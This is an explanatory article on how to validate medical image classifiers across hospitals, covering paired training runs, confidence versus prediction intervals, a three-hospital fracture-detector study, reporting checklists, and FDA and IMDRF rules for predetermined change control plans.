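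Their claim that even a little local data helps adapt a model has weaker support, because resetting the thresholds of Rahman and colleagues' glaucoma networks on a small local sample made no clear difference to balanced accuracy.

Much of this dispute is about two different decisions: whether a hospital should switch on a particular classifier, and whether a developer should include a training change in the product. The hospital's own patients are the best evidence for the first. The second requires results from more than one hospital, because repeating the test at one doesn't show how the change performs at others. The remaining disagreement is about how much a hospital can infer from results elsewhere, which depends on how much results vary between hospitals, and researchers can measure that variation.

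### Why did the classifier pass?

Pohjonen and colleagues, who developed the StrongAugment method, raise the different objection that nobody can list everything that differs between two hospitals' images. If a network does well at the second hospital, its developers don't know whether it can handle new equipment or whether the two hospitals' images happened to be alike. An external test can therefore reveal a failure on one dataset, but not the reason for a success or how to correct a failure.

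Researchers also suggest testing on images altered in a known way. If a network is right on 90% of the original images and 50% of the same images with inverted colours, the inversion must account for the whole drop, because the patients and labels are the same. The researchers used 15 kinds of alteration, including blurring, compression and changes of brightness, and applied them at increasing strengths. A developer can then see how much change a network tolerates before it starts to fail.

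But researchers can test only the alterations they think of and can program. They can't program the difference between patients in Delhi and patients in Dresden, or between two hospitals' definitions of an ulcer. An external test includes these differences even when nobody has noticed them. Researchers can learn more about causes from an external test if they choose the hospitals deliberately, as the team in northern Spain did when it compared two hospitals that used the same model of X-ray machine.

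### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Evidence that fits it | What the sample size counts |
|---|---|---|
| This classifier works at this hospital | Recent local images with reliable diagnoses, and repeated checks | Patients |
| This classifier works at hospitals of this kind | One fixed classifier, tested at many such hospitals | Hospitals |
| This training change helps in general | Classifiers trained with and without the change on many datasets | Datasets |
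| This change helps by making the classifier less sensitive to colour | The same images with and without a known colour change, scored by classifiers with and without the training change | Patients and training runs |

Strong evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another. A test on 50,000 patients at one hospital may show almost beyond doubt that a classifier works there, but it is only one result for judging whether the classifier works at other hospitals. A training change that helped on nine datasets out of ten may be a good choice for a developer, but a hospital can't tell from that record whether the change will help on its own patients.

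### Designing the study

To test whether flips and rotations help capsule classifiers in general, researchers would first write down their criteria for success, including the measure, the smallest gain worth having and the largest loss they would accept on any one dataset. Rahman and colleagues fixed such a rule before testing pooled training data. Without one, a team with three measures and five datasets can nearly always find a combination that improved.

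Researchers then need datasets from separate sources. Kvasir-Capsule from Norway, SEE-AI from Japan, Galar from Germany, the Delhi images and the KID collection would give them five, if they limited the test to classes labelled in all five. The CV2024 training data would not count as a sixth, because nearly all its frames come from Kvasir-Capsule and SEE-AI. The researchers should also search for identical files across the collections.

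Within each dataset, they keep all of a patient's videos together when dividing the frames into training, tuning and test sets, so that no test frame has a near-copy in the training set. Christodoulou and colleagues found that only 65% of the classification papers they reviewed had a test set in their data split at all.

The researchers train every network in pairs. Both members of a pair have the same starting weights, the same training frames and the same tuning effort, and only one has flips and rotations. They repeat this with several seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and *r* is the correlation between the two members of a pair, the difference has a standard deviation of

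σ × √(2(1 − *r*))

With Hanson and Jha's average σ of 0.0092, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is 0.013 if the runs are unrelated and 0.0092 if their correlation *r* is 0.5. With *r* at 0.5, the team would need only about half as many runs to detect the same gain. Sharing a seed doesn't guarantee a high correlation, because a change in augmentation also changes the course of training, so the team has to calculate *r* from its own results.

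To see how the change works on unfamiliar images, the researchers train on four datasets, test on the fifth and repeat this until every dataset has been the test once. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this for any model built from several studies. With five seeds and two versions, it takes 50 training runs. Alternatively, the team could train on each dataset alone and test on the other four, which also takes 50 runs. This imitates a hospital that trains on its own images, while the first design imitates a company that pools data from many hospitals. Training on single datasets gives 20 combinations of training and test data, but the results are not independent because each dataset appears in eight of them. Results from the leave-one-out design overlap too, since any two of its training sets have three datasets in common.

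For each test dataset, the team reports the AUC with and without the change. It also reports sensitivity and specificity at a threshold it chose on the tuning images, and converts them to false alarms and missed cases at a stated prevalence, as in the glaucoma screening example. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration at least as important as the AUC in an external test, because it varies more between hospitals. One simple measure of calibration is the number of cases that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. For a model of deaths from COVID-19, this ratio was 0.65 across 24 groups of patients, so the model predicted about 50% more deaths than occurred.

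Finally, the researchers remove parts of the change to find out which part matters. For flips and rotations, they would train some networks with flips alone and others with rotations alone. They could also check the suggested cause by testing the networks on rotated copies of the test images. If flips and rotations work by making a network insensitive to orientation, the network trained without them should lose more accuracy on the rotated copies than the network trained with them.

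### Five datasets and a sixth

Suppose such a study finds that a training change changed accuracy on five test datasets by +0.04, +0.03, +0.02, −0.01 and −0.03. The mean change is +0.01. The five changes differ from the mean by 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, −0.02 and −0.04, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.0034. Dividing by four, one less than the number of datasets, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.029.

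The 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average gain over all hospitals like these five:

0.01 ± 2.78 × 0.029 / √5, or about −0.03 to 0.05

The multiplier 2.78 comes from the *t* distribution and is larger than the usual 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread. The change may well have no average effect.

A hospital that played no part in the study needs a prediction interval, the range in which the result on one further dataset is likely to fall:

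0.01 ± 2.78 × 0.029 × √(1 + 1/5), or about −0.08 to 0.10

The 1 under the square root accounts for the spread between hospitals, and the 1/5 accounts for the uncertainty about the average. A gain of 0.08 or a loss of 0.06 would be unsurprising at a sixth hospital.

Now suppose that each test dataset has 4,000 images from different patients, and that exactly one of the two versions of the classifier is right on 15% of them. A researcher who pools all 20,000 images and treats each as a separate piece of evidence gets a gain of 0.01 with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.015. That is strong evidence of a gain on new patients from these same five sources, but the hospital needs to know whether the classifier would also gain on a sixth source.

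Adding images to each dataset would hardly narrow the prediction interval for the gain on a new dataset. With 4,000 images, chance in the choice of patients gives each dataset's measured gain a standard deviation of about 0.006, while the measured gains have a standard deviation of 0.029 across datasets. Because variances add, the standard deviation of the true gains is √(0.029² − 0.006²), or about 0.028. Even with millions of images in every dataset, the interval would be −0.08 to 0.10 to two decimal places.

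Adding datasets narrows both intervals, but only the confidence interval shrinks towards zero width. The table uses the same mean and standard deviation for every number of datasets.

| Number of datasets | 95% confidence interval for the average gain | 95% prediction interval for one more dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.026 to 0.046 | −0.079 to 0.099 |
| 20 | −0.004 to 0.024 | −0.053 to 0.073 |
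| 100 | 0.004 to 0.016 | −0.048 to 0.068 |

With 100 datasets, researchers could be confident that the change helps on average. But if the gains follow a bell curve, it would still hurt at a little over a third of hospitals, because its true effect varies between hospitals. To narrow the prediction interval further, they would have to find out what causes this variation, such as the equipment or the labelling rules, and make a separate prediction for each kind of hospital.

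These intervals can be wide in practice, as they were for the COVID-19 model. Its 24 groups of patients came from 16 countries, and the largest had 25,056 people. The average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval for a new group of 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

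The choice of unit of analysis also changes how convincing the glaucoma results look. The 95% interval for the average gain from LAB normalisation was 0.046 to 0.060. But the gains on the three test collections were 0.110, 0.033 and 0.016, and treating the collections as the unit widens the interval to about −0.07 to 0.18. The gains on all three collections are encouraging, but the narrow interval describes only how reliably the method works on those three.

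The formula assumes that the next hospital resembles the ones in the study as much as they resemble one another. Public datasets come largely from university hospitals, so gains at rural clinics could fall outside the interval more than one time in 20. Five results are also too few to check whether the gains follow a bell curve.

The width of the prediction interval helps determine how much local testing a hospital needs. If the interval is narrow and entirely positive, a local test mainly checks that staff have installed the classifier correctly. If it runs from −0.08 to 0.10, the hospital can learn very little from results elsewhere, as Youssef and colleagues argue.

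### A fracture detector at three hospitals

AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) describes a test of RBfracture, a commercial program that looks for broken bones in the limbs on X-rays. Researchers led by a group in Rotterdam tested it on 500 consecutive patients from each of three university hospitals, in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and reported results for each site. Consecutive patients give a realistic mix of easy and hard cases, while a researcher who picks cases tends to pick clear ones. The results appeared in the journal *Radiology* in August 2026.

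Sensitivity was 80% to 86% and specificity 93% to 96%, and the team found no significant difference between the hospitals overall. But on X-rays of the wrist, hand and fingers, the program found 75% of fractures at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the others. A reader who saw only the average of 87% wouldn't know that the program missed a quarter of these fractures at one hospital. AuntMinnie's percentages are more useful than its counts, which can't be right because they give the overall sensitivities as shares of all 500 patients, when only patients with a fracture count towards sensitivity.

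Van Der Zwart, Ruitenbeek and colleagues (2025) had presented what appears to be the same study at a European radiology congress, with AUCs of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95. They described the program's performance as robust and generalisable, but called for local validation because of the wrist and hand results. By the formula above, these three AUCs give a prediction interval for a fourth hospital from about 0.79 to the maximum of 1, which includes both mediocre and excellent results.

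The poster's weak result is also hard to explain because differences between hospitals are mixed up with differences between years. The Copenhagen images date from 2018, the Berlin ones from 2021 and the Rotterdam ones from 2022. One of the researchers sits on an advisory board of the program's maker. The study tested one finished product, so it supports a claim about that product at hospitals like these. To learn whether a training change had improved the product, the team would have had to run the earlier version on the same 1,500 patients.

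Combined results can also hide which images are external. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes a hip fracture classifier that researchers tested on 760 patients from an internal test set and 1,006 from three external ones. If the results were combined into a single figure, 43% of the patients would come from the internal test set.

### What researchers have to report

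Medical journals use checklists so that readers can judge a study. The imaging checklist CLAIM applies to image classifiers, as do two recent checklists, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 items and replaced an earlier checklist for prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe how the patients and settings in their test data differ from those in their training data, and state whether they measured how performance varies between hospitals. If they rebalanced the classes in training, they also explain why and how they did so, and state whether they corrected the probabilities afterwards. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy to AI. It has 40 items, including new ones on how researchers collected and divided their data.

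These checklists give readers more information, but they don't set a minimum for the evidence. A team can complete every item after testing one training change with one seed at one external hospital, as long as it reports this. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend TRIPOD-Cluster, an extension for data that come in groups, such as patients from several hospitals.

Researchers do not always report how often two versions of a classifier were right on the same images, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate it. A table showing how many images were classified correctly by both versions, by only one and by neither would let readers check the claimed gain.

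### American rules for planned changes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they are sold in the United States. If a company retrains its classifier and the change is significant, the new version may need another review. To avoid repeated reviews, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one.

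The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three main parts. The company lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The current version, issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts. A plan can include retraining on new images or adapting a classifier to a new make of scanner, provided that the device's purpose stays the same. The guidance is not binding, but by law the company needs the FDA's authorisation before it uses a plan.

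Such a plan resembles a sound study. The company fixes its acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training and tuning data. If a modified classifier doesn't meet the criteria, the company records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This exception needs care, because a team that looks hard enough for an outside cause may find one, and a second test gives the classifier another opportunity to pass by luck.

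The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose a company accepts any update that lowers AUC by no more than 0.01 from the previous version. Five updates could each lose 0.01 and pass, leaving the classifier's AUC 0.05 below that of the original device the agency reviewed. Comparing the new version with the original would reveal the decline.

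A company has to state whether it will make a change on every device or adapt the classifier to each site, and for site-specific changes it describes the local conditions that call for them. The plans therefore allow the local adjustment that Youssef and colleagues want. For a change on every device, a company could meet a criterion for average performance over all its test images even if the classifier had become worse at one hospital. To prevent this, it could limit how much performance may fall at each hospital.

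Regulators in other countries are moving in the same direction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national agencies, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* on 6 August 2026. IMDRF recommends that acceptance criteria be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and that companies not release changes that fail to meet them. The document is not a regulation, and some countries may not accept such plans.

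The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which covers them from design to monitoring in use, is still a draft from January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.
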